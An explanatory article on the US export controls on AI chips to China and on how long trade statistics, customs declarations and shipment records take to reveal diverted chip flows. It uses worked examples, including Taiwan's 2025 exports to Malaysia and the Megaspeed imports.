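# How long it takes to detect AI chip flows from trade, customs and procurement records

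## What is being tracked, and how the delay is measured

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, and most of them reach users inside servers, commonly eight chips to a server. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China because it says they help China modernise its armed forces and carry out surveillance, but chips have still reached China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

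A country's stock of AI chips limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. To estimate China's stock, governments, researchers and journalists try to reconstruct the flow of chips from trade statistics, shipment databases, tenders, company accounts, licence data and court files. All of these sources lag behind the shipments, and some chips never appear in any of them. The length of the delay depends on what counts as detection, so the terms need defining before the records are discussed.

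### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first general controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). From then on, exporters needed a licence to send China chips above a set performance level, or servers containing them. The controls also apply to certain chips made abroad with American technology, so they can cover a processor shipped from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States.

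A year later BIS tightened the limits. The original test had two parts, raw performance and the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia had stayed within the limits by selling China versions with slower links. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, so that buyers could not wire together more small chips instead. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than forty destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam but not Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it wanted the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put these changes into force on 17 November 2023.

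Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to comply with the earlier curbs (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs*, 2025). On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia had by then sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Washington reversed course in July 2025 and granted the first licences in August. By then China had begun to restrict H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026).

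In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made this a rule on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, but would now judge them case by case. The exporter must certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American users have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. Licensed H200s therefore have to depart from the United States and pass through American export paperwork, which matters to anyone following the trade. The rule has not yet led to large sales, and in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing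 revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter.

The latest change came on 16 November 2026, when BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists its main parts. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, with an exemption for companies that have their headquarters in the United States and meet certain reporting conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also resets the terms for the United Arab Emirates, where only preapproved entities escape the requirement. It took effect on 19 November. Before that date a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without asking Washington, and so no licence file exists for most of the sales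 that matter in the years from 2022 to 2026. (An earlier scheme for worldwide licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created such files, but BIS never enforced it.)

### The route of one server

Diversion means sending a chip bought for a permitted buyer or country to one that would have required an export licence. An example is a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2023, that is diverted to a Chinese data hall.

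An AI chip's route begins at a factory in Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor. TSMC or a packaging firm then joins the processor to its memory and tests the finished chip. These companies hold order books and customer files that outsiders never read, so the public sees little beyond company revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has pressed chip factories and packagers to check whom they are working for, through its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

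A server maker, in Taiwan or elsewhere, then mounts the chips on boards and builds the server. Each time the chips or the server cross a border, someone files a customs declaration giving the value, weight, destination and HS code (the international customs number for that class of goods). Statistical offices add up the declarations under each code and publish the totals by month and country, without company names.

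Next, the chip designer sells to server makers and distributors, the distributors resell, and each seller issues an invoice. The public sees only a line in the designer's accounts, which can mislead because it records where the customer was billed rather than where the goods went. Fortune (2025) quotes Nvidia's stock filing as saying that products booked to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere".

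The distributor hands the server to a freight forwarder, a firm that books cargo space and prepares shipping documents for other firms. The air waybill names the shipper and consignee and describes the cargo. Customs in the country of arrival, say Malaysia, collects an import declaration with much the same details. Commercial data firms obtain these declarations from some countries and sell access to them, so this is the only stage of the journey at which an outsider may see a company's name next to a shipment.

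The server then goes from Malaysia to China, and the records of this leg tend to be unreliable. Moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination (transshipment) is ordinary commerce, and Singapore has traders and system integrators whose business is buying servers and shipping them on, according to an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He also said that most reported cases of the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Smugglers blend into this trade. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they work through shell companies overseas and relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. A customs record of the final leg may well exist but list the wrong goods.

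The evidence improves again once the chips reach China. Chinese law does not forbid the resale of chips under US export controls, as Epoch AI points out, so dealers there can advertise. An online listing, a photograph of a crate, a sales contract or a public tender may identify the exact model. But such evidence usually doesn't link the server to the shipment that brought it in.

CNAS models a variant of the route that is harder to spot. A genuine cloud company in a third country buys servers in bulk directly from the manufacturer, installs some of them and re-exports the rest. Every document covering the servers' delivery to the data centre can then be accurate, so someone has to count the machines on site to detect the re-exports.

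### Four ways to gain computing power

Smuggling is one of several ways Chinese companies obtain computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. China also imports chips legally, either under a licence or, like the H20 before April 2025, without needing one. It makes its own chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series, and Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres abroad.

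Smuggled chips, legal imports and domestic production all add to the stock of chips in China, but rented capacity does not. The chips stay in Malaysia or wherever the data centre is, and the customer in China sends in data and gets results back. For years, export controls largely did not cover this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that a company renting out computing capacity exports nothing, because it ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The rule of November 2026 changed this for large customers. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access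 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. A government can in principle cut off rented capacity in this way, but it has no comparable control over servers already in China.

The channels overlap in places. CNAS's list of China's sources includes Ascend chips fabricated by TSMC in Taiwan, and that production was under US investigation as of mid-2025. Those chips count as Huawei products but had to cross a border, while an Ascend chip made entirely in China leaves no trade record. If a Chinese company's subsidiary buys H100s without a licence for a data centre in Malaysia, it breaks rules in force since November 2023 but adds nothing to the stock of chips in China. Other chips that investigators list as diverted may have stopped before reaching China. A count of diverted chips is therefore not a count of chips in China, and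 estimates that treat the two as the same deserve some suspicion.

Adding up the channels requires a common unit, because a chip of 2020 and a chip of 2025 differ several times over in speed. Analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts every chip as the number of H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI measures performance by how many operations on 8-bit numbers a chip can perform per second. In one smuggling case in its database the goods were 400 A100s, the model before the H100. Each A100 manages about 31.5 percent of an H100's rate, so

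400 × 0.315 = 126 H100e.

BIS sets its limits in a related unit, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The threshold for data centres is 12 million of these units, equivalent to 750 H100s, so one H100 scores about 16,000. The H200 scores the same, although it has faster memory and runs many models better. Both units measure only arithmetic speed, which is adequate for tracking a stock of chips but only a rough guide to what the owner can do with them.

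### Three lags and a detection rate

Three separate waits lie between a shipment and the moment the outside world can treat it as established.

- **Publication lag** is the time from the shipment to the day an outside analyst can read a record of it.
- **Recognition lag** is the time from then until someone identifies the flow as diversion.
- **Confirmation lag** is the time from recognition to an official charge, blacklisting or court finding.

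To illustrate how the delays add up, suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur buys 50 servers with eight H100s each (400 chips) and gets them to China two weeks after they arrive in Malaysia.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The servers fly from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur | 10 March 2024 | |
| A commercial database lists the Malaysian import | 9 May 2024 | 60 (publication lag) |
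| A researcher finds that the importer has no data centre | 5 December 2024 | 210 (recognition lag) |
| US prosecutors publish an indictment | 5 December 2025 | 365 (confirmation lag) |

The delays add up to 635 days, a little under 21 months, and the buyer in China has been able to use the chips for nearly all of that time. An analyst willing to act on a well-founded suspicion can count the chips after 270 days. One who waits for prosecutors needs the full 635 days, and even then has only an allegation that has yet to reach a verdict. The delay is two weeks shorter if measured from the chips' arrival in China, which is one reason to distrust any lag figure given without its start and end dates.

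Real cases do not always run in this order. Sometimes the indictment is the first thing the public can read, and all three lags end on the same day. Governments may also recognise a flow long before outsiders do. For example, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into suspected diversion involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that says its business is legitimate and lawful, in 2024. It asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commerce and Justice departments set out these steps in a statement of 17 November 2026, at least 22 months after the investigation began.

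Procedure accounts for some of the confirmation lag. Since October 2022, when a foreign government stalls an American inspection, BIS policy has been to wait 60 days before putting the company on a list of unverified parties. A further 60-day process follows before the company can go on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which US technology may go only with a licence. The two periods add up to four months from the request for an inspection, even if the host government is the only party causing delay.

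All three lags cover only shipments that somebody eventually found. The **detection rate** is the share of a flow that anyone ever discovers. Suppose the trading company in Kuala Lumpur had three competitors that each sent 400 chips to China and were never discovered. The detection rate would be 25 percent, which is also Epoch AI's median assumption for real diversion, and the 635-day lag would apply to only a quarter of the chips.

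A late discovery still allows the researcher to correct earlier estimates. On 5 December 2024 the researcher can add 400 chips to the estimate of China's stock and date them back to March, which corrects the series for those months. One discovery may also lead to others because, as Epoch AI observes, catching a repeat offender exposes their earlier transactions. The competitors' 1,200 undetected chips are missing from every later total, and the gap widens with each further undetected shipment. An analyst can allow for them only by guessing the detection rate, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

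## Official trade statistics

Monthly trade statistics are published quickly and are usually the first official trace of a shipment available to outsiders. *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), from the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce's news service, cited Taiwanese government data on 12 May showing that Malaysia had imported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs in April. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the family of chips that includes Nvidia's AI accelerators. The April shipments were therefore visible 12 to 41 days later, but only as a single total that did not identify buyers, chip models or later destinations. Trade statistics alone are hardly ever enough to recognise a diversion.

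### From customs declaration to monthly total

U.S. exporters or their agents file a declaration called Electronic Export Information in the government's Automated Export System. The Census Bureau compiles these filings into the official monthly export figures, according to The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Sought on the Automated Export System* (2026). H200s that go to China under the January 2026 rule have to leave from the United States, so they should appear in this system, but a server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur does not.

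Taiwan's figures therefore matter more for most of the chip trade. 財政部關務署's *貿易統計資料問題*, a question-and-answer page from Taiwan's customs administration, explains the counting rules. Taiwan records exports at their value on leaving the island (free on board, or FOB) and imports at their value on arrival, including freight and insurance (CIF). Since 2016 the totals have also covered goods that pass through bonded warehouses, logistics centres and free-trade zones, so they include a server that a trader stores in a free-trade zone before sending it abroad.

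Traders can also ask the customs administration for confidentiality if they think a published line would reveal their business. This could matter a good deal for AI servers, where one large buyer can account for much of a month's trade in a narrow category.

Some declarations arrive too late to be counted in the month the goods travelled. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Revision Procedure for Merchandise Goods Trade*, the bureau revises the previous month's totals and broad categories of goods each month, but not the detail by country. Each June it moves late declarations to the month the goods travelled and republishes three years of data. If the paperwork for a server exported in March 2026 came in late, the server would first appear under a later month, and the bureau would not move it to March until June 2027, about fifteen months after it was exported.

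### How long each country takes

A shipment's delay depends on when in the month it left, so the table below gives the shortest and longest delays. The dates for the United States and Hong Kong come from the U.S. Census Bureau's 2026 calendars and the Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *Schedule of Regular Press Releases on Statistical Data, January to December 2026*. For the other countries, the table uses actual release dates. Taiwan's come from Taipei Times (2025), China's from SMM's *China's Q1 2026 Trade Surpasses 11 Trillion Yuan, Up 15% YoY* (2026), Singapore's from data pages published by Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, and Malaysia's from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *External Trade Statistics, Jan 2021* (2025).

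The last row concerns UN Comtrade, the United Nations database to which national offices send their figures. Many analysts use it through BACI, a cleaned annual version. World Trade Atlas (2026), a website that draws on BACI, still had no data later than 2024 when it updated its page on AI hardware on 8 June 2026.

| Source | Period covered | Published | Days after a shipment on the last day | Days after a shipment on the first day |
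|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | April 2025 | 8 May 2025 | 8 | 37 |
| China (totals only) | March 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 14 | 44 |
| Singapore | May 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 17 | 47 |
| Malaysia | November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 19 | 48 |
| Hong Kong | October 2026 | 26 November 2026 | 26 | 56 |
| United States | September 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| UN Comtrade, through BACI | 2025 | not yet on 8 June 2026 | more than 159 | more than 523 |

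These dates are for headline totals, and detail by product can take longer. China's first release gives little more than total imports and exports. 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室's *中国总体贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a monthly report from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, had a breakdown of April's trade by 26 May, but the category that would include servers, "electronic equipment", made up 48.4 percent of China's exports. China also publishes January and February together. In 2026 the joint figures came out on 10 March (Xinhua, *China's foreign trade up 18.3 pct in first two months of 2026*, 2026), 68 days after the first shipments they covered.

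Most first figures are provisional. Malaysia labels its latest month as preliminary. Taiwan issues preliminary and then final values, and revises the previous year every February and September. Hong Kong publishes trade values first and the volume and price figures about three weeks later (17 December for October 2026), so analysts have to wait to learn how much of a jump in value came from higher prices. These revisions are unlikely to hide a change as large as Malaysia's in 2025, but figures quoted for the same month can differ by a few percent depending on which release they come from.

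The government shutdown of autumn 2025 disrupted the release of U.S. trade statistics for about half a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Release Schedule Updates* moved the August figures from 7 October to 19 November, so a shipment made on 1 August appeared in the statistics after 110 days instead of 67. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the figures jointly with the Census Bureau, then worked through the backlog. The October data came 35 days late, on 8 January 2026, and the November data 21 days late, on 29 January (BEA, 2025). Successive notices postponed the December data by 14 days and the January data by seven (BEA, 2026). The February figures came out on 2 April, 33 days after the end of the month, which is a normal interval.

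Investment Executive reported that Statistics Canada also postponed its September release, because it relies on the Census Bureau for data on Canadian exports to the United States and those data were missing.

### Which codes cover AI chips

The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing everywhere, and countries may add further digits of their own. An AI chip's HS code changes as it moves from the chip factory to the finished server.

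| Stage | Code | What the code covers | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Chips for phones, cars and appliances |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Gaming cards and many other computer parts |
| Add-on unit | 8471.80 | Other units of data-processing machines | A mixed group of computer equipment |
| Complete server | 8471.50 | Processing units | Ordinary servers without AI chips |

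Nvidia places its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Two decisions by U.S. Customs and Border Protection are consistent with this. *NY N359764* (2026) concerns the GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 18 trays with four GPUs each, and lists the code 8471.50.0150. *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) puts a separate graphics unit under 8473.30.5100.

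Other sources vary in the codes they use. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a data page, uses 8471.80 to represent servers, which would miss racks classified the way American customs classifies them. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a commercial report, names 8473.30.1180 as the main code for GPUs but uses the six-digit 8473.30 because not every country reports the longer code. Comparing countries therefore means losing any precision the extra digits offer.

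Even the longest codes would not isolate controlled chips, because customs classification depends on what an article is and does, while the export rules depend on how fast a chip computes. Boards with the H100 and the much weaker H20 belong in the same class of goods, although for more than a year only the H100 needed a licence for export to China. The six-digit totals are also very large. OEC puts world imports in 2023 at $304 billion under 8542.31 and $35 billion under 8471.80. World Trade Atlas, which groups similar codes, warns that they cover all chips, computers and parts. At the two-digit level, chapter 84 includes PCs, AI servers and nuclear reactors, as Tom's Hardware points out.

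Average prices partly get around this problem. At $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, an eight-GPU server costs $240,000 to $400,000, hundreds of times as much as a cheap laptop. Where a statistics office publishes the number of units or their weight along with the value, a sudden rise in value per unit suggests that expensive machines have replaced ordinary ones. The rise doesn't show whether those machines are controlled servers or expensive uncontrolled ones, and it is harder to see in months when ordinary machines are shipped too.

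Adding up all four codes would also count some chips two or three times. The same processor may leave Taiwan as a bare chip, return on a board and leave again inside a server, and each crossing adds to the world trade total.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in early 2025

The $2.74 billion figure for April came from a pseudonymous account on X, @kakashiii111, which cited official Taiwanese data. Nenni reprinted the post on a chip-industry forum in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*. The post gave annual totals of $817 million for 2022, $1.276 billion for 2023 and $4.877 billion for 2024. For 2025, it gave $1.12 billion for January, $626.5 million for February, $1.96 billion for March and $2.74 billion for April, a four-month total of $6.45 billion. These figures are Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, although headlines called them Malaysia's imports, and they exclude shipments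 to Malaysia from elsewhere.

Published figures for March disagree, even though each goes back to Taiwanese government data.

| Where published | Description of the goods | March 2025 | March 2024 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | "Computer systems", heading 8471 | $1,874 million | $402 million | $3.4 million |
| Post reprinted by Nenni | "GPUs", no code | $1,960 million | not given | about $56 million |
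| TrendForce | "Computer systems", heading 8471 | $2,401 million | $161 million | not given |

(The post claims a 3,400 percent increase on 2023 for March, and the $56 million follows from that.)

Tom's Hardware took its figure from a post by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, who labeled it "HS84718". That means code 8471.80, which covers add-on units, rather than the whole heading, which includes laptops and tablets. Heim credited @kakashiii111 with finding the figure, so the first two rows probably share a code. Their 5 percent difference could come from a revision or from currency conversion. Adding the $60.83 million of computer parts that Tom's Hardware reports separately brings the first figure to $1.93 billion, still less than $1.96 billion. The 2023 figures are far apart, so a shared code is likely at best.

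Unless it contains an error, TrendForce's figure must cover different goods from Tom's Hardware's. It is larger for March 2025 but smaller for March 2024, so neither category can include the other. TrendForce may have used 8471.50, the code for complete servers. The two figures would then describe separate goods, and Taiwan would have sent Malaysia $4.27 billion worth of computing equipment in March 2025, more than twice what Tom's Hardware reported. Neither article gives enough detail to confirm or rule this out. Anyone reusing either number should check the Taiwanese database and note the full code.

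The parts figure also shows the risk of choosing a code too early. An analyst who watched only 8473, the code Nvidia uses for its accelerators, would have seen $60.83 million in March and might have missed the surge.

**How many chips, and how much power.** To convert April's total into chips, assume that each GPU, with its share of the server, costs $30,000 to $50,000:

$2.74 billion ÷ $50,000 = 54,800 GPUs

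$2.74 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 91,300 GPUs

Assume also that each GPU needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the cooling are included:

54,800 × 1.4 kW ≈ 77 MW

91,300 × 2 kW ≈ 183 MW

This range is probably too wide because it pairs the most expensive chips with the lowest power draw and the cheapest with the highest, while newer chips tend to cost more and use more electricity. At $50,000 and 2 kilowatts per GPU, the result is 110 MW; at $30,000 and 1.4 kilowatts, it is 128 MW. On the same assumptions, the $6.45 billion from January to April would correspond to 129,000 to 215,000 GPUs and roughly 260 to 300 MW.

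The GPU count would be too low if the code covers mostly boards without servers, because each GPU would then cost less than assumed, and too high if much of the value was ordinary computer equipment.

The estimate in megawatts can be compared with Malaysia's data-centre capacity, because chips that stay in the country need somewhere to run. If Malaysian data centres had switched on 100 MW of new capacity fit for AI servers during those four months, they could have housed between a third and two-fifths of the imports. The rest would have been in storage, in a factory or in another country. The comparison has to use capacity that was running or about to run, because an announced data centre may take years to draw power, and it has to exclude halls without the power and cooling that dense AI racks require. A shortfall in capacity would not prove diversion, since companies often buy servers before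 the building is ready, but one that lasted a year would be hard to explain innocently.

The case for diversion rather than ordinary trade rests mainly on timing. Tom's Hardware reported that exports of computer systems from Taiwan to Malaysia rose sharply in December 2023, just after the United States tightened its controls on China. Fortune reported in March 2025 that worried American officials had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. By then, Singapore had charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the final users in transactions worth about $390 million.

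That sum equals 6 percent of what Taiwan sent Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, so a scheme of the same size could have taken place without a visible rise in the trade figures. The 400 chips in the Kuala Lumpur example would be worth $12 million to $20 million at the prices above, less than 1 percent of April's total. A surge of several billion dollars is too large to be evidence of any particular scheme, and a scheme could have taken place without any surge.

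Several ordinary explanations also fit. Companies had a reason to buy before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to take effect. Heim raised this possibility in April, and also suggested that the chips might be processed in Malaysia before being shipped elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* mentions stockpiling for Malaysian cloud projects as well as resale to Chinese buyers.

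Taiwan's finance ministry also attributed April's total exports, the second-highest on record, to customers building inventory during a 90-day pause in new American tariffs. Taipei Times reported that exports to every major market except Europe grew by double digits, and that those to Mexico tripled. Taiwanese firms assemble servers in Mexico for North American buyers, so smuggling into China is an unlikely explanation for that increase. ING, a Dutch bank, asked at the time whether the surge in exports to Southeast Asia was only temporary, helped by comparison with a weak month the year before.

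However, American tariffs do not apply to servers that stay in Malaysia, so the pause can explain the surge only to the extent that Malaysian factories were finishing goods for the American market. Some factories were doing this. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* describes the country as a major hub for AI server production and names Super Micro and Taiwan's Wiwynn among the companies that a new Malaysian permit rule might affect. A GPU that enters such a factory may leave lawfully for a data centre in the United States.

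Neither deadline explains the growth in 2024, when the annual total nearly quadrupled, because the Diffusion Rule and the tariffs came later. Only a lasting source of demand can explain that growth, whether data centres in Malaysia, server assembly, diversion or some mixture. Demand from data centres could also be a problem for export controls. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centres, so part of the growth may be capacity rented to Chinese companies.

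These explanations imply different patterns in the following months. Early buying should be followed by a slump in imports after the deadline. Assembly should raise Malaysia's exports of finished servers, mostly to countries other than China, and a building boom should raise electricity use at data centres. If diversion were the main cause, imports would stay high without a matching rise in exports or power use. None of these later data were available on 12 May 2025. The trade figures had shown within two weeks that a great deal of equipment was moving, but finding out why would take months and require other kinds of records, so adding the April GPUs to China's stock at that point would have been a guess.

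### Mirror statistics

Every international sale should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's trade figures. Mirror statistics compare the two. If Taiwan reports sending $100 million worth of servers to a country that reports receiving $60 million, someone may have undervalued the goods, recorded them under the wrong code or sent them elsewhere. The method is useful because a smuggler has to deceive both customs services in the same way to avoid leaving a gap, but honest trade also produces gaps.

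Hong Kong shows why. In July 2026 it exported goods worth HK$672.5 billion and imported HK$677.4 billion, according to the Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *External merchandise trade statistics for July 2026* (2026). Hong Kong makes little of this itself, and most of its exports are re-exports, goods that arrived from one place and left for another largely unchanged. Take an ordinary server that needs no licence. A trader in Hong Kong buys it from Taiwan for $300,000 and sells it to a company in Shenzhen for $330,000. The four entries might look like this:

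| Office | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Export to Hong Kong | $300,000 |
| Hong Kong | Import from Taiwan | $303,000 |
| Hong Kong | Re-export to mainland China | $330,000 |
| Mainland China | Import, made in Taiwan | $332,000 |

The first pair differs by $3,000 because Hong Kong's figure includes freight and insurance. In the second pair, Hong Kong reports a $330,000 sale to the mainland, but the mainland reports no import from Hong Kong because it lists the server as an import from Taiwan, where it was made. The mainland therefore reports a $332,000 import from Taiwan, while Taiwan reports no matching export to the mainland. An analyst who didn't know about Hong Kong's role might mistake either of the last two gaps for smuggling.

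Taiwan also lists its imports by country of production, so it sometimes appears as a source of its own imports. This happens, for instance, when a customer sends back a faulty machine or when a board returns from simple processing abroad.

Freight probably explains little of the gap between export and import figures for AI servers, which are worth a lot for their weight. Timing can matter more. A server that leaves on 31 March and lands on 1 April is counted in different months in the two sets of figures, and one expensive consignment can distort a narrow category, though the difference cancels out over a longer period. Classification is harder to deal with. If the exporter declares a rack as an add-on unit under 8471.80 and the importer declares it as a processing unit under 8471.50, both codes show a gap that disappears only when the analyst compares totals for the whole heading, which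 also includes laptops.

Comparing Canadian and American figures for Canada's exports to the United States is not useful, because Canada uses the American data. Taiwan is difficult to compare because the international databases do not list it under its own name. BACI places it in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), which had the largest share of world exports of integrated circuits in 2024, at 23.9 percent. GTAIC's *Taiwan Foreign Trade*, a commercial report, uses the figures of Taiwan's trading partners in place of Taiwan's own. That gives a usable estimate of Taiwan's trade but leaves no separate Taiwanese figures to compare it with. A proper mirror comparison for AI servers has to start from Taiwan's national database.

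A more basic weakness is that the method can miss smuggling along the usual route because the export and import records match. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia with correct papers produces two matching entries, and its later diversion does not change them. If the smuggler then declares it as tea both on leaving Malaysia and on entering China, those entries match as well. The records show a gap only when the two declarations differ, for example when a trader tells the truth on export but lies on import to avoid Chinese customs questions or tax.

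For Malaysia, it is more useful to start with the country's imports of AI servers and boards, then subtract its exports and the machines running in its data centres. The remainder should be in warehouses and factories. A server declared as tea on export would be missing from the export figures for servers, so this calculation would count it as still in Malaysia. If enough servers left that way, the remainder would be implausibly large. Trade statistics supply the imports and exports, within the limits of the product codes, but the number of installed machines has to come from the data centres. An analyst needs the importers' names to know which buildings to check.

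## Shipment records and the Megaspeed imports

Monthly trade totals don't name companies, but the papers filed for each shipment do, and data firms sell copies of those papers from some countries. Reporters used them to work out that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had brought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia by November 2025. Similar records have revealed far less about onward shipments to China. A search covering three years of shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China found about $13.4 million worth of restricted chips.

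### What the papers contain

When goods travel by sea, the carrier issues a bill of lading, which is a receipt for the cargo and evidence of the contract to carry it. It lists the sender (the shipper), the recipient (the consignee), the ports, the number of packages, the weight and a short description of the goods. An air waybill serves much the same purpose for air freight. The carrier combines the details of every consignment on board into a manifest and files it with customs. These documents do not normally include the price of the goods, and the carrier takes the description from its customer without opening the boxes.

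Freight forwarders can hide the seller's identity in shipment records. A forwarder often issues its own bill of lading to the seller, then books space with the carrier in the forwarder's name. The carrier's bill of lading, and therefore the manifest, may list only the forwarder as shipper.

The trader or a customs broker files the customs declaration separately. In many countries, the form has a field for a description in the trader's own words, alongside the HS code, value and quantity. Most searches for AI chips depend on that description because the HS codes are too broad to identify them.

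American exporters file Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System, giving the final recipient, any intermediate recipient and, for controlled goods, the export-control classification and licence. For air freight, they generally have to file at least two hours before the scheduled departure, so officials at BIS and customs can review the details before the shipment leaves the country. Federal law keeps individual filings confidential, and outsiders get only the monthly totals.

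Even officials can't use the system to see shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia, and its records are only as accurate as what exporters declare. In one American case, prosecutors allege that shipping and export papers described Nvidia GPUs as adapters and contactor controllers, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*.

### Records on the market

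US customs releases sea manifests to the public, and commercial databases usually list them within days or weeks. It does not release air manifests in the same way, so the US data is a poor guide to AI chips, which are valuable enough to ship by air. Data firms sell customs declarations from other countries, and these can cover air as well as sea freight. The published investigations into AI chips have relied mainly on records from Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam and India.

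Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed gives an idea of how soon such records become available. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a firm called Big Trade Data, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' summary of the report, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The records included a batch of chips that arrived in November 2025, and Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) covered Bloomberg's findings on 23 December. The records of that batch were therefore available within 52 days of its arrival, or within 23 days if it arrived at the end of November. Company-level data can be about as fast as official trade statistics, but one example doesn't establish a normal interval, and a vendor may obtain one country's files much later than another's.

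Shipments from India to Russia also surfaced fairly quickly. According to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data, reported in GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, a Mumbai pharmaceutical company sold Russian companies more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s between April and August 2024. The finding was public before President Biden left office in January 2025, less than five months after the last sales.

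Other searches fail because the records lack detail. WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, found trade data showing that Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, had sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over three years. The reseller was advertising servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. But the records did not identify the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained a restricted Nvidia chip, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

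### How shipments drop out of the records

A search by product name misses goods shipped under a false description. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The servers had allegedly been declared as electronic components for re-export to another Asian country, so an analyst searching purchased shipment data for "Nvidia" or "H100" would not have found them under that description. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* puts their value at about $12.1 million and reports that officials linked them to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted operations, one of which involved 72 servers.

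A vague description causes the same trouble even when no one intends to deceive. "Computer server" accurately describes both a machine with eight H100s and one with no AI chips. The analyst then has to rely on the price or weight, which traders sometimes leave blank.

Databases built on sea manifests omit air cargo. In one case The Wire China describes, the chips went by plane from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, so American sea manifests would not list them. Someone who bought only those manifests could easily conclude that no AI chips had been shipped.

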